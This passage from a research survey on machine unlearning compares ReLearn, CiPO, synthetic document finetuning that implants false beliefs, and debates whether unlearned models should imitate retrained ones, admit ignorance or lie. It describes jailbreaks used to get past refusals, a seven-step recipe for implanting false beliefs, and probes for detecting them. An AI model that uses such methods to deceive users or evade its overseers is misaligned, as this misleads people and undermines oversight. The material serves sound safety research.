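On 200 questions from TOFU's 10 per cent forget set, ReLearn scored 0.81 for forgetting and 0.98 for retention. The NPO version with the best retention scored 0.99 for forgetting and 0.58 for retention, and its answers to forget-set questions were mostly unreadable. In a test on machine-written private data, three volunteers rated ReLearn's answers 4.72 out of 5 for relevance and 4.90 for fluency. They rated NPO's answers about 1.2 for both.

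These forgetting scores are not comparable with forget quality. An answer counts as forgotten if it contains less than 30 per cent of the key details in the true answer or contradicts it. A vague answer can easily meet this standard, even if the model still gives the true answer a much higher probability than any other specific answer. This is a real possibility, given what happened to AltPO without its penalty.

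Two further tests provide some reassurance, although both measure only the text that the model produces. When Xu and colleagues used a jailbreak prompt, which is designed to get around a model's training, ReLearn's forgetting score rose by 6.9 per cent while NPO's fell by 9.1 per cent. Storing the weights in a less precise number format lowered NPO's score by 18.2 per cent and raised ReLearn's by 1.4 per cent.

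A vague answer can avoid revealing facts but still sound unnatural. When asked how the invented author Elvin Mammadov had contributed to fiction, the model replied that "the individual in question" had enriched it with "a unique blend of cultural perspectives".

### Replacing the reasoning as well

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so the reasoning can reveal the true answer even when the final answer is false. *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) replaces both the reasoning and the answer. The model first writes a false answer, then reasoning that leads to it. In one example, the question is which author was born in Taipei on 15 April 1992, and the true answer is Wei-Jun Chen, another of TOFU's invented authors. In the replacement reasoning, the model names a "Shun-Lin Kao" instead, then checks the birth date and confirms it, so training teaches it to imitate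 verifying a false fact.

Training begins with ordinary cross-entropy on these false accounts. In each later round, the current model answers the question again, and a preference loss makes the false account more likely than the model's new answer. The loss compares average log-probabilities per token, so long chains of thought do not get extra weight. Fresh answers let the method target leaks that appear during training, and using a fixed set weakened the unlearning.

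Li, Chen and Ding tested the method on R-TOFU, a version of TOFU with reasoning added, using an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. All the scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. They are for the 10 per cent forget set, and the last column is accuracy on school-level mathematics problems:

| | Answer forgotten | Reasoning forgotten | Utility | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
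| Refusal in the answer only | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0 |
| NPO | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Scrambled internal representations | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| CiPO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Changing only the answer barely changed the reasoning. CiPO removed much more from the reasoning and preserved nearly all of the model's mathematical ability. A method that pushes the model's internal representations of the reasoning toward random values removed even more, but it reduced the model's utility more than CiPO did.

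The experiments also support Mekala and colleagues' finding about the old answer. Li, Chen and Ding saw almost no forgetting after the first stage, which trained the model only on false accounts. Most of the forgetting came with the preference loss, which also lowers the probability of the model's current answers.

For a more realistic test, Li, Chen and Ding used 260 questions about real people that the model could already answer, half of them to be forgotten. Accuracy on the forget questions fell from 80 to 32 per cent, while accuracy on the others rose from 79 to 81 per cent. A language-model judge rated how much of the true answer remained in the reasoning, and the average score fell from 0.79 to 0.44. The model still answered almost a third of the forget questions correctly, although Li, Chen and Ding describe the knowledge as completely removed.

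## Training on documents that state a false version

The question-and-answer methods train the model on each false fact only as a reply to a question. Synthetic document finetuning puts the false fact into thousands of machine-written documents and trains the model on them as if they were ordinary web text. This is meant to make the model use the claim as general knowledge about the world, not only as the answer to one question.

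### How the documents are made

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe the method in work done mostly at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. One of their examples is a set of wrong tips for baking cakes, such as heating the oven to 450°F instead of 350°F and using frozen butter. The procedure has seven steps:

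1. Write a "universe context", a detailed account of a world in which the false claim is true.
2. Reduce the account to a list of key facts, such as the oven temperature.
3. For each key fact, have a language model list types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks or news articles.
4. Turn each type into specific ideas, for example a handout on oven settings for baking students.
5. Generate several documents from each idea, with the whole universe context in the prompt.
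6. Have the model criticise and rewrite each document, removing leftover placeholders and any sentence that gives the true fact.
7. Train the target model to predict the next token of these documents.

The universe context settles questions that a bare claim leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would still have the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. Without a shared answer, the documents would contradict each other.

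A typical run uses 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total. This is more than six times the size of Eldan and Russinovich's forget set. Generating the documents with Claude 3.5 Haiku costs about $80 per claim.

Training on these documents uses ordinary cross-entropy loss, with no penalty on the true version. In Mekala and colleagues' experiments with false answers, training this way was not enough for unlearning. Documents might work better because they state the false claim in many wordings and settings, but that needs testing.

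Wang and colleagues reported in a June 2025 correction that the revision step strengthens the implanted beliefs only modestly. They had first reported a large effect because a bug left the universe context out of the prompt for the first drafts. This made some drafts inconsistent, and revision repaired them.

### Testing the implanted beliefs

Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with that claim in a wide range of contexts. They tested twelve false claims in three groups. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as a $5 billion AI project called Gateway in place of the real $500 billion Stargate. Others changed earlier events, for instance by saying that a Delaware judge upheld Elon Musk's Tesla pay package. The "egregious" group contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that the results of mathematical expressions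 depend on where you are.

The tests included multiple-choice questions, some with the true and false versions side by side, and open questions with answers graded by a language model. In the hardest test, the model was given full accounts of both versions and asked to reason about which was more likely.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and the other models usually gave answers that matched the false claims, but scores on the hardest test fell as the claims became less plausible. For example, after training on a false cubic law of gravity, Haiku used it to solve a physics problem, but identified it as wrong when shown it alongside the correct law.

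Telling a model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles only slightly lowered its score on the hardest test. Putting the true account in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, had a larger effect. The model then mostly chose the true version in multiple-choice questions, though its open-ended answers changed much less. Further training on unrelated math problems did not weaken the false beliefs.

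### The unlearning demonstration

Wang and colleagues also used the method to overwrite dangerous knowledge. They trained Haiku on false accounts of how to make ricin, methamphetamine and Molotov cocktails, and how to break into a laboratory of the highest biosafety level.

The trained model still refused direct requests for help, so to test its knowledge, the researchers got past its refusals with a prompt containing 400 examples of an assistant complying with such requests. The original model then gave real information, while the trained model almost always gave the false version. For example, its recipe for a Molotov cocktail listed orange juice, baking soda and mint leaves.

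A second attack searched for a string of text that would make the model comply. After 250 search steps, it had failed on the original model but worked on the trained ones, which gave false information every time. This supports the idea that the false version had replaced the true one, but it also suggests that training weakened the refusals. The models' score for refusing harmful requests fell from 0.96 to 0.90. General abilities stayed about the same, and the models trained on false chemistry did no worse on a college chemistry test.

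The two attacks stop a model from refusing to answer, but they do not lead it to reject the false version it has learned. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could ask for several versions of a procedure and compare them, or check the answer with a search tool, but they test neither approach. They also did not try to recover the true knowledge by further training, although they note that many unlearning methods fail that test. Their demonstration therefore shows that the model usually gives the false version first, which could mislead a careless attacker, but it does not show that the true version has been removed.

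### Belief depth

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, propose a more demanding standard called belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from the model's original training. It has three parts:

- **Generality:** the model uses the fact in tasks and inferences that are only indirectly related to it.
- **Robustness:** the model keeps the belief when it examines its own reasoning or when someone argues against it.
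- **Internal representation:** the model's activations for the implanted claim resemble those for statements it knows to be true.

For the cake claim, a test of generality might use prompts that don't mention the claim, such as a request to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A model that believes the claim should give a higher budget, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. To test robustness, Claude 4 Sonnet points out contradictions over four turns of conversation and tries to get the model to abandon the claim.

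The internal test uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. Wang and colleagues had already used a version that needs only two averages. With a(s) for the activations on a statement s, the probe computes

$$d = \bar a_{\text{true}} - \bar a_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(s) = d \cdot a(s)$$

A high probe score means that the activations lie on the "true" side. The probe, built from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish, was 95 per cent accurate on simple statements about cities and the sizes of numbers. After document training, it often classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. Slocum and colleagues trained a slightly different linear probe on general-knowledge questions.

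### Prompts, edits and documents compared

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They compared document training with two cheaper methods.

The first was a system prompt asserting the claim, chosen as the most convincing of 20 versions that Claude wrote. The second was mechanistic editing, which changes selected weights to replace one association with another, such as linking "capital of France" to Rome instead of Paris. For this, the researchers used AlphaEdit and split each universe context into single-sentence edits.

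| Method | Distant inferences | Under challenge | Ordinary truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Usually follow the false claim | Belief often collapses | Usually reads the claim as true |
| Mechanistic editing | Rarely follow the false claim | Weak | Weak |
| Documents | Usually follow the false claim | Belief usually holds | Usually reads the claim as true |

The system prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the model can still use its original knowledge. Mechanistic editing also failed, because a short edit such as "the amendment passed by 52 to 48" does not identify the amendment, so the model cannot connect it with the rest of the story. A longer edit gives more context, but the extra words blur the internal representation that the method needs to change. Adding more rewordings of each edit did not reliably help.

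Document training was least successful on claims that contradict basic world knowledge. The model trained on a false cubic law of gravity used the law in physics problems, but identified it as the error when asked to find the mistake in a text about it. The probability that the original model assigned to the false option in a multiple-choice question predicted fairly well how deeply training would instil a claim, explaining about 60 per cent of the variation across the 24 claims on most tests.

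More reasoning did not generally undo the beliefs. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, on six of the false claims and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. Its position changed during the reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. The researchers suggest that current training may not teach models to question firmly held beliefs, so a future model could behave differently. However, among models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones.

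A model can deeply believe a false claim without having unlearned the true one. In one answer about cakes, Qwen's reasoning included both temperatures and described 350°F as the common advice, but its final answer was 450°F. Anyone reading that reasoning would have seen the true temperature. This hardly matters if the aim is to change what the model acts on, but it defeats the purpose if the true version is a dangerous recipe or someone's private address.

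### A stricter probe

The ordinary probe is trained on facts that nobody has implanted. Slocum and colleagues also trained an "adversarial" probe on implanted facts, to see whether anything in the activations distinguishes the false ones. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B by the same method, and the probe's data also included 20 facts that the model already knew. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out. Including implanted true facts prevents the probe from succeeding just by recognising machine-written training data.

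The probe identified most of the false claims, but it missed three of the five about events before the model's original training data ended and all of those about later events. When trained without the implanted true facts, the probe caught more of the claims about earlier events but still none about later ones. The model has no true version of the later events, so claims about them are of little use as evidence about unlearning.

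A successful probe does not prove that the model disbelieves a claim. Part of this probe's signal came from features that respond to hypothetical situations or to how normal a text seems. The training documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages, which may have been enough to mark their claims as unusual.

*How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, which replicates some of Wang and colleagues' results, treats measurement as the main problem. It argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of clear-cut beliefs. On that view, the cubic-gravity model has no single true belief for a better test to uncover, and it is more useful to ask how the model behaves in the situations a developer cares about.

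### What the documents need

Slocum and colleagues started with documents that were vague, inconsistent and obviously machine-written, then had Claude correct one kind of fault at a time. Making the documents agree with the universe context and stating the claim more directly each helped substantially. Making the documents more realistic mattered much less.

The documents instilled the claims about equally well whether they cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened some results, but those rewrites also made the documents more generic.

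In one experiment, every document began by stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. This weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones, although the model could easily identify the documents as false when asked. Of the training texts tested, only conversations with an instruction to pretend that the claim was true produced no belief in any group of claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model then learns to play a role without changing its ordinary answers.

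Models began to believe plausible claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. Belief in egregious claims kept rising with more documents. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using a larger set. For one egregious claim, however, reducing the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered belief from 80 to 50 per cent with the same amount of training.

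### How far the belief spreads

The variety of the training documents affects how far a belief spreads beyond direct questions. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed only the number of different prompts used to write them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. These paraphrases worked about as well as the varied documents on direct questions, but much less well on distant inferences. A developer who tested only direct questions could conclude that paraphrases were enough.

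Llama had seen the false claims only in English, but its answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean agreed with them as often as its English answers did.

This spread helps when an indirect question might otherwise reveal the old fact, but it can also damage true knowledge. For example, the false law of gravity affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The unchanged chemistry score in the unlearning demonstration is reassuring, but a general exam might miss errors in a few closely related facts.

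Two other projects give less direct evidence. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted their opinions less on questions further from the training topics, but the shift still influenced their behaviour in other tasks. Anthropic has trained Claude on documents to align it with the company's written principles. Together with two other kinds of training, this helped reduce misconduct in test situations unlike those in training. Both projects trained values or opinions, which may spread differently from facts.

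### False biology documents in *Deep Ignorance*

The most serious evidence against document training as a safeguard comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Their main method was to filter texts about potentially dangerous biology out of the training data, then train models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. These models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. The researchers used false documents to try to strengthen that resistance.

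Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote a collection of 24,453 biology documents in two ways. The "weak" version replaced numbers, technical terms and names with wrong ones that a non-expert might accept, but left basic biology alone. The "strong" version kept the subject of each passage and replaced the content with misplaced terms from high-school cell biology. For example, one sample describes the anthrax bacterium as a virus. O'Brien and colleagues mixed each version into the final phase of training for a filtered model, but the EleutherAI page for the released models lists this training as coming afterwards.

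They measured knowledge with two sets of questions from a public biology test. In the first, the model sees four options and chooses one. In the second, it scores each answer separately without seeing the others. EleutherAI reports these accuracies before any attack:

| | Four visible options | Answers scored separately |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Filtered model | 35.4% | 24.4% |
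| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

On the second set, the filtered model already scored at the level of guessing, so training on false documents could hardly lower its score further. But it might make the true material harder to learn later. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on the original, accurate documents.

The false documents slowed relearning slightly on questions with visible options. They did not improve on filtering in the other tests and attacks, and often raised the models' scores. The researchers found no convincing evidence that adding the documents was worthwhile.

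O'Brien and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that text full of biology vocabulary made the models better at guessing. The test is known to be vulnerable to shortcuts, and always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the full version, although the researchers had removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The second explanation is that the weak rewrites preserved true basic biology, which could have helped a model rule out some wrong answers.

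Their other explanation is that Claude rewrote each document separately, so the collection never described one coherent false world. This fits the finding that consistency matters. Wang and colleagues used tens of thousands of documents to support one consistent account, whereas here a similar number covered a whole field, and nothing ensured that two papers on the same organism received the same false details. Few individual claims can have appeared in anywhere near the 2,000 documents that Slocum and colleagues needed.

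A better-designed version might still work. The experiment also began with models that had little of the relevant knowledge, so it is weaker evidence about overwriting what a model already knows. But it did test further training on the true material, an attack missing from the Anthropic demonstration, and the false documents offered almost no protection against it. In a smaller experiment on jailbreaks, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters to comply incompetently with harmful requests, and this was also largely ineffective.

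### Traces of the training

Training on thousands of documents about one claim can make a model bring the subject up unprompted. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and unanimous support for its approval. When asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model mentioned Relyvrio.

They reduced this effect by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages and by starting every synthetic document with a fixed tag, whose tokens they left out of the loss. The model can then associate the sudden appearance of the subject with the tag, while still learning the claim from the rest of the document. Belief in the claim stayed strong, but the model still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than before training.

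Some models could also name the subject of their recent training when asked. They did so about equally often whether the question described the information as true or false, so they were probably naming a subject they had become likely to mention, not detecting a lie. Asking the models whether they held any surprising beliefs also often revealed the subject, probably because the documents used words that express surprise.

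The activations contain a trace even when the model is reading about something else. Slocum and colleagues ran Qwen3 1.7B on 2,000 samples of ordinary web text before and after training it on documents without the tag or the added web pages. They then averaged the change:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left[a_{\text{trained}}(x) - a_{\text{original}}(x)\right]$$

Training appears to have affected more than the model's processing of text about cakes, because the average change in its activations on unrelated text (Δ) also reflected the implanted claim. Many of the 20 most likely tokens decoded from Δ concerned that claim, and adding more of Δ to the trained model's activations made it produce text resembling the synthetic documents. The results were similar across six claims.

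Training on fewer documents weakened both the trace and the belief. Training on 8,000 documents with a larger share of ordinary text reduced the trace and preserved the belief, but took much more computation.

Computing Δ requires access to the activations of both models. If a developer released a model's weights from before and after unlearning, anyone could compute Δ and use it to look for the subject the developer had tried to remove.

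## What an unlearned model should say

The methods described so far train models toward different answers, partly because their developers disagree about how an unlearned model should answer. Suppose someone asks an unlearned model where Wilhelm Wattenbach was born. It could give the answer a retrained model would give, even if that is a wrong guess. It could reply that it doesn't have the information. Or it could give a false answer that the developer chose in advance, such as New York.

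Mekala and colleagues aim for a model that behaves like the retrained one, and they accept answers that are sensible but made up. They leave open whether an unlearned model should say "I don't know" instead, and suggest that developers adjust the model afterwards to behave as they prefer. The criteria in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, by contrast, count an invented fact about the target as a failure, so an answer that satisfies Mekala and colleagues' judge could fail under those criteria.

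### The case for imitating the retrained model

The argument has four steps:

1. Unlearning a forget set means undoing its influence on the model.
2. The forget set has never influenced a retrained model.
3. The retrained model's behaviour therefore shows what the model would do without that influence.
4. So the unlearned model should do the same, even where the retrained model invents an answer.

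*Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", defends the first step as a matter of definition. It proposes using the term only when the forget set is precisely defined and nobody can tell the resulting model apart from a retrained one, and using other terms for other goals.

The main advantage of this standard is that nobody has to decide how the model should answer each possible question. It also catches a mistake that improves simpler scores. A retrained model may get some answers partly right, as *Position* points out, so less overlap with the true answer is not always better. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing should get about a quarter right, so one that gets none right is probably using the knowledge to avoid the correct answers. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) also prefers indistinguishability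 to any single score.

Privacy is another reason to make an unlearned model answer like a retrained one. If an observer can't tell the two apart, the unlearned model's answers don't reveal that anyone asked for a removal.

The formal definition, which Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, set out in order to criticise it, compares probabilities because training involves chance. Let U be the unlearned model, R a retrained model, and T any set of possible models:

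$$P(U \in T) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(R \in T) + \delta$$

The same must hold with U and R swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ make the two harder to tell apart. For example, T could be the set of models that give Wattenbach's birthplace as Rantzau. If retraining produces such a model 2 per cent of the time, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, unlearning can produce one at most 2.3 per cent of the time.

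### From "would" to "should"

The first three steps concern the effect of the data on the model. The fourth follows only if the people who asked for the removal wanted that effect undone and nothing more. This may be true of a novelist who objects to the use of a pirated copy, but it is less likely of someone who wants a chatbot to stop giving out their address. If other pages in the retain set let the model work out the address, a retrained model may give it too. Under the formula, if a retrained model reveals the address 40 per cent of the time, the unlearned model is allowed to reveal it about 44 per cent of the time.

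Alkhatib and colleagues compare a model that never trained on someone's data but may still reveal private information about them with one that did train on the data but is guaranteed not to reveal such information. They prefer the second, where the guarantee is a statistical limit on how often the model produces the unwanted output. They also cite evidence that generative models can reproduce copyrighted content that was not in their training data.

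Their other objections weaken the argument less. They point out that a small change to a model's weights can greatly change its output. In a model that computes a × b × x, with a = 1,000 and x = 1, raising b by 0.001 raises the output by 1. This is a good reason not to measure unlearning by the distance between two sets of weights, but the formal definition doesn't do that. T can be any set of models, including all those that give a particular answer, so the definition limits behaviour directly. They also object that a company could forge a training record showing that it had never used the data. That is a problem for anyone checking the company's claim, regardless of what the model should say.

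*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) would call the task in the formal definition "untraining", while *Position* would keep the word "unlearning" for it. Both papers separate undoing the influence of particular data from other goals that people call unlearning.

The third step also has a problem, because missing data alone does not determine how a model answers. In TOFU's largest test, the retrained model has trained on 3,600 questions about other invented authors, each with an answer. It probably learned to answer every question of that kind, whether or not its training data covered the author. But if a developer's models readily admit ignorance, as Llama 2 chat does, imitating the retrained model may produce nearly the same answers as admitting ignorance.

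### The case for admitting ignorance

When a model admits that it doesn't know something, it gives the user a reason to look elsewhere without creating a false belief. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, make admitting ignorance the standard for what they call honest unlearning. In their framework, a model is dishonest if it confidently reconstructs the forgotten knowledge, invents a substitute, or drops its refusal when someone rewords the question.

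One of their examples is Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn from sale because of its risks to the heart. After unlearning with a method that scrambles its internal representations, the model made up a description of the drug. Believing that description would leave a patient worse off than getting no answer.

The usual objection to refusals is that they reveal what the developer removed. How much a refusal reveals depends on how often the model refuses other questions. Suppose a model says it has no information in reply to 90 per cent of questions about removed people, 60 per cent about obscure people who weren't removed, and 1 per cent about celebrities who weren't removed. That reply multiplies the odds of a removal by 1.5 for an obscure person and by 90 for a celebrity. It is therefore much weaker evidence of removal for a private person than for a film star, because the model gives the same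 reply about many other obscure people.

An admission of ignorance may also be untrue. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists "That hasn't been included in my training data" among its stock replies for refusal training. This is false if the model is unlearning something from its training data. "I don't have that information" is true only if the unlearning worked. "I can't discuss this person" is true either way, but it most clearly suggests a removal.

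Gu and colleagues found that refusal training can produce frequent refusals while leaving much of the knowledge in place. Their model often said it didn't know the answers to questions about hazardous biology, yet it still did well on multiple-choice questions about the same material. They also asked each refused question a second time. If a model refuses 80 questions out of 100 and then refuses 40 of those again, its score is

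$$0.80 \times \frac{40}{80} = 0.40$$

In another test, Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions, then replaced it with "I like the weather in California." Some models trained with gradient ascent often chose the sentence about California. When the researchers shuffled the order of the options, the rate dropped toward chance, so the models had been responding to the option's position rather than its meaning.

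None of the nine existing methods that Gu and colleagues tested met all their conditions for honesty. Their own method starts with a model whose representations have been scrambled and trains it to treat the forgotten topics internally as questions to refuse. Its score for refusing twice was nearly double that of the second-best method. The refusals are more consistent, but as Gu and colleagues acknowledge, consistency does not prove that the model is honest.

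### The case for a chosen falsehood

A developer who chooses the false answer can check before release that it isn't somebody's real address or a serious accusation. If the model makes up a new answer each time, nobody can check its answers in advance. A false answer also doesn't show that anything is missing, so someone looking for the information has less reason to keep trying.

The same consistency makes a fixed false answer more misleading than invented answers that vary. If a model is equally likely to name any of 20 towns, two independent answers will agree only one time in 20, so a user who asks twice will usually notice the discrepancy. A model trained on one false town will name it both times. Mekala and colleagues' remedy is to use several alternatives per question and filter out uncertain answers. When the filter removes an answer, the user gets none, which in practice is much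 like a refusal.

Gu and colleagues reject replacement, arguing that invented substitutes mislead users more than an open statement of uncertainty would. A defender of deliberately false answers could reply that some users should be misled, such as someone trying to make a poison, but the model would also mislead a student or safety officer who asked the same question.

### A fictional wizard

For Harry Potter, imitating a model retrained without the forget set is a reasonable aim if the developer defines that set carefully. A model retrained without the novels but with Wikipedia would still be able to name Harry's friends, while one retrained without either might answer as if he were an ordinary person. The first model may be enough for a publisher worried about copied passages, so no single answer is right for every model that has "forgotten Harry Potter".

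A claim of ignorance about a character as famous as Harry Potter would sound odd and suggest a removal, but this does little harm if the developer has announced the removal anyway. A false answer is also fairly harmless, since few people will make an important decision because they believe Harry Potter is an actor. But Harry Potter is also an ordinary English name, so readers could mistake a false medical history, such as the history of diabetes that Eldan and Russinovich's model produced, for that of a real person with that name.

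### A living private person

The choice of replacement answer matters more under European law when the person is real. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to keep personal data accurate and up to date, and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.

Two complaints by noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, test how this applies to chatbots. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (noyb, 2024) describes the first, in which ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure instead of saying that it didn't have the date. OpenAI refused to correct the date and said it could block it only by blocking everything about the person.

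The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, who asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint (noyb, 2025), ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. The complaint asks Norway's data protection authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about him.

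Holmen's case is a strong argument against accepting whatever made-up claims a retrained model would produce. A model can produce a false story about someone without having seen that story in training, and it may be more likely to do so for a private person who rarely appears in its training data.

Neither case has given a clear legal answer. noyb still listed the Holmen complaint, which Ireland's Data Protection Commission now handles, as pending in November 2026. The earlier complaint reached a complaint-handling unit at the same authority in January 2025, and noyb's tracking page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending late that year.

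The main European penalty against ChatGPT has not settled the matter either. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, mostly over issues other than accuracy. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the court ruled only on jurisdiction, not on whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

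The accuracy rule may not cover every invented answer. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen argues that whether a made-up statement about a person counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. Under that test, the more convincing a replacement answer is, the more likely the law is to apply to it.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that the federal, Alberta and British Columbia privacy regulators found that OpenAI had breached their accuracy rules with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because it had not checked how accurate the models were about individuals and had given users inadequate warnings. OpenAI disputed most of the findings. It told the regulators that removing specific personal information from a trained model was not currently feasible, so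 it handles deletion requests by blocking the information in ChatGPT's answers and filtering it out of future training data. It has since developed a way to block single details about a public figure while leaving the rest available.

These cases suggest that deliberately false answers are the hardest option to defend, although none of the cases is about unlearning. OpenAI can at least argue that ChatGPT's errors are unintended, but a developer who trains a model to give a living person a false birthplace has made the error on purpose, possibly in response to that person's own deletion request.

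Admitting ignorance is the best choice here. When the question is about a private person, it reveals little, but the model must actually lack the information. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that the GDPR covers data inside a system as well as data that users see, so hiding false information is not enough. If regulators accept that view, a model that says "I don't know" while keeping the information in its weights might not comply either.

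### A dangerous laboratory procedure

Imitating a retrained model could be too weak a standard for dangerous knowledge. A model retrained without any document describing a procedure might still work out the steps from ordinary chemistry, and an exact imitation would do the same. The developer cares whether the model can help someone carry out the procedure, not where it learned how. Alkhatib and colleagues' limit on outputs makes most sense in cases like this.

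A model can safely admit ignorance if the knowledge is really gone. An attacker learns to look elsewhere, but revealing that a developer removed instructions for making a nerve agent does little harm, since people would expect that. If the knowledge is still there, though, the admission shows attackers a good target for a jailbreak.

A false procedure could waste an attacker's time, which is the best argument for lying in any of these three cases. But a wrong temperature or ingredient might injure someone by causing a fire or releasing a toxic gas, and a safety officer might rely on the false chemistry to decide which substances to store apart. A useful false procedure must be both convincing and harmless to anyone who follows it. This is difficult because the most convincing versions will often be close to the real procedure. Wang and colleagues' recipe for a Molotov cocktail, with its orange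 juice and mint leaves, is safe to follow but would convince very few people.

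## What tests of the Harry Potter model found

Eldan and Russinovich published their model and invited others to look for knowledge of Harry Potter that they had missed. In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024), a security specialist, describes running the model on a 2019 iMac with default settings. Shostack began with a few questions meant only to check that the software worked, and was surprised when the model mentioned Harry Potter by name.

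### Ten questions on a home computer

Shostack used three kinds of prompt. Some described a character without naming him. Others used words that the developers might have overlooked, such as "muggle", Rowling's word for a person without magic. The rest used phrases made of ordinary words, which a list of distinctive names could easily miss. These are the ten prompts, grouped by subject:

| Subject of the prompt | What the model produced |
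|---|---|
| A boy who lived under the stairs | A story about Timmy, who finds a hidden tunnel |
| A boy who survived an evil wizard's attack (asked twice) | Nothing; then ten-year-old Jack, attacked on a camping trip |
| "Muggle" (asked twice) | A "harry harris" series by Jasper Fforde; then the right meaning, from the "Harry Potter book series by Terry Pratchett" |
| "He who shall not be named" (asked twice) | Voldemar Grunther, from a video game; then the villain of a Harry Potter series by Michael Scott |
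| "Mudblood" (asked three times) | A rare magical creature; a low-level player in a video game; an insult for people of mixed ancestry |

Two answers named Harry Potter, and Shostack counted two more, which mentioned Harry Harris and Voldemar, as close. The last answer about "mudblood" did not count because the question had already called the word a slur. The descriptions without names revealed nothing, and Shostack calls them too generic in *Eternal sunshine of the spotless LLM* on the Shostack + Friends Blog.

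In later trials that were not included in the count, the model did worse. Shostack had misremembered one of the phrases, which should have been "the boy who lived". Given the correct wording, the model added "in the cupboard", where Harry sleeps at his aunt and uncle's house. When asked why a man called Harry Potter might find his name a nuisance, it answered that he shared it with the hero of J.K. Rowling's series.

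Ten prompts from one person can't show how often the model leaks, but they refute Eldan and Russinovich's claim, in their abstract, that they "effectively erase" the model's ability to recall the series. The two researchers also reported some leaks that they found themselves. Shostack had read only an informal account of the method, and suspects that anyone who knew about the dictionary of 1,500 terms would have assumed it covered "muggle" and not asked the model about that word.

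### Correct facts from invented books

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) had already found the same mixture of true facts and false titles in a larger search. The paper introduced a score for judging whether a model saw a text during training, and computed it for about 1,000 passages from the first four novels with both the original Llama 2 and the Harry Potter model. For 188 passages the two scores were nearly the same, which suggested that unlearning had changed little there. When the Harry Potter model continued these passages, GPT-4 rated ten of the continuations at least 4 out of 5 for similarity to the real story.

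They also picked out 103 of 1,000 questions in the same way. The model's answers to these questions shared more words with GPT-4's reference answers than its other answers did (0.23 against 0.10, where 1 means that every word of the reference appears). Asked what guards the vaults at Gringotts, the wizards' bank, it correctly answered a dragon, but placed the bank in a "Harry Roper" series by T.L. Knighton. It also correctly said that the spell "Alohomora" unlocks doors, but credited it to a series called "Magic for Good". In other answers it named Hagrid's giant spider, Aragog, without disguise.

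The researchers selected these passages and questions because unlearning seemed to have failed on them, so the examples show what the model could still produce, not how it usually answered. They also did not report the original model's answers for comparison.

### 77 or 98 per cent

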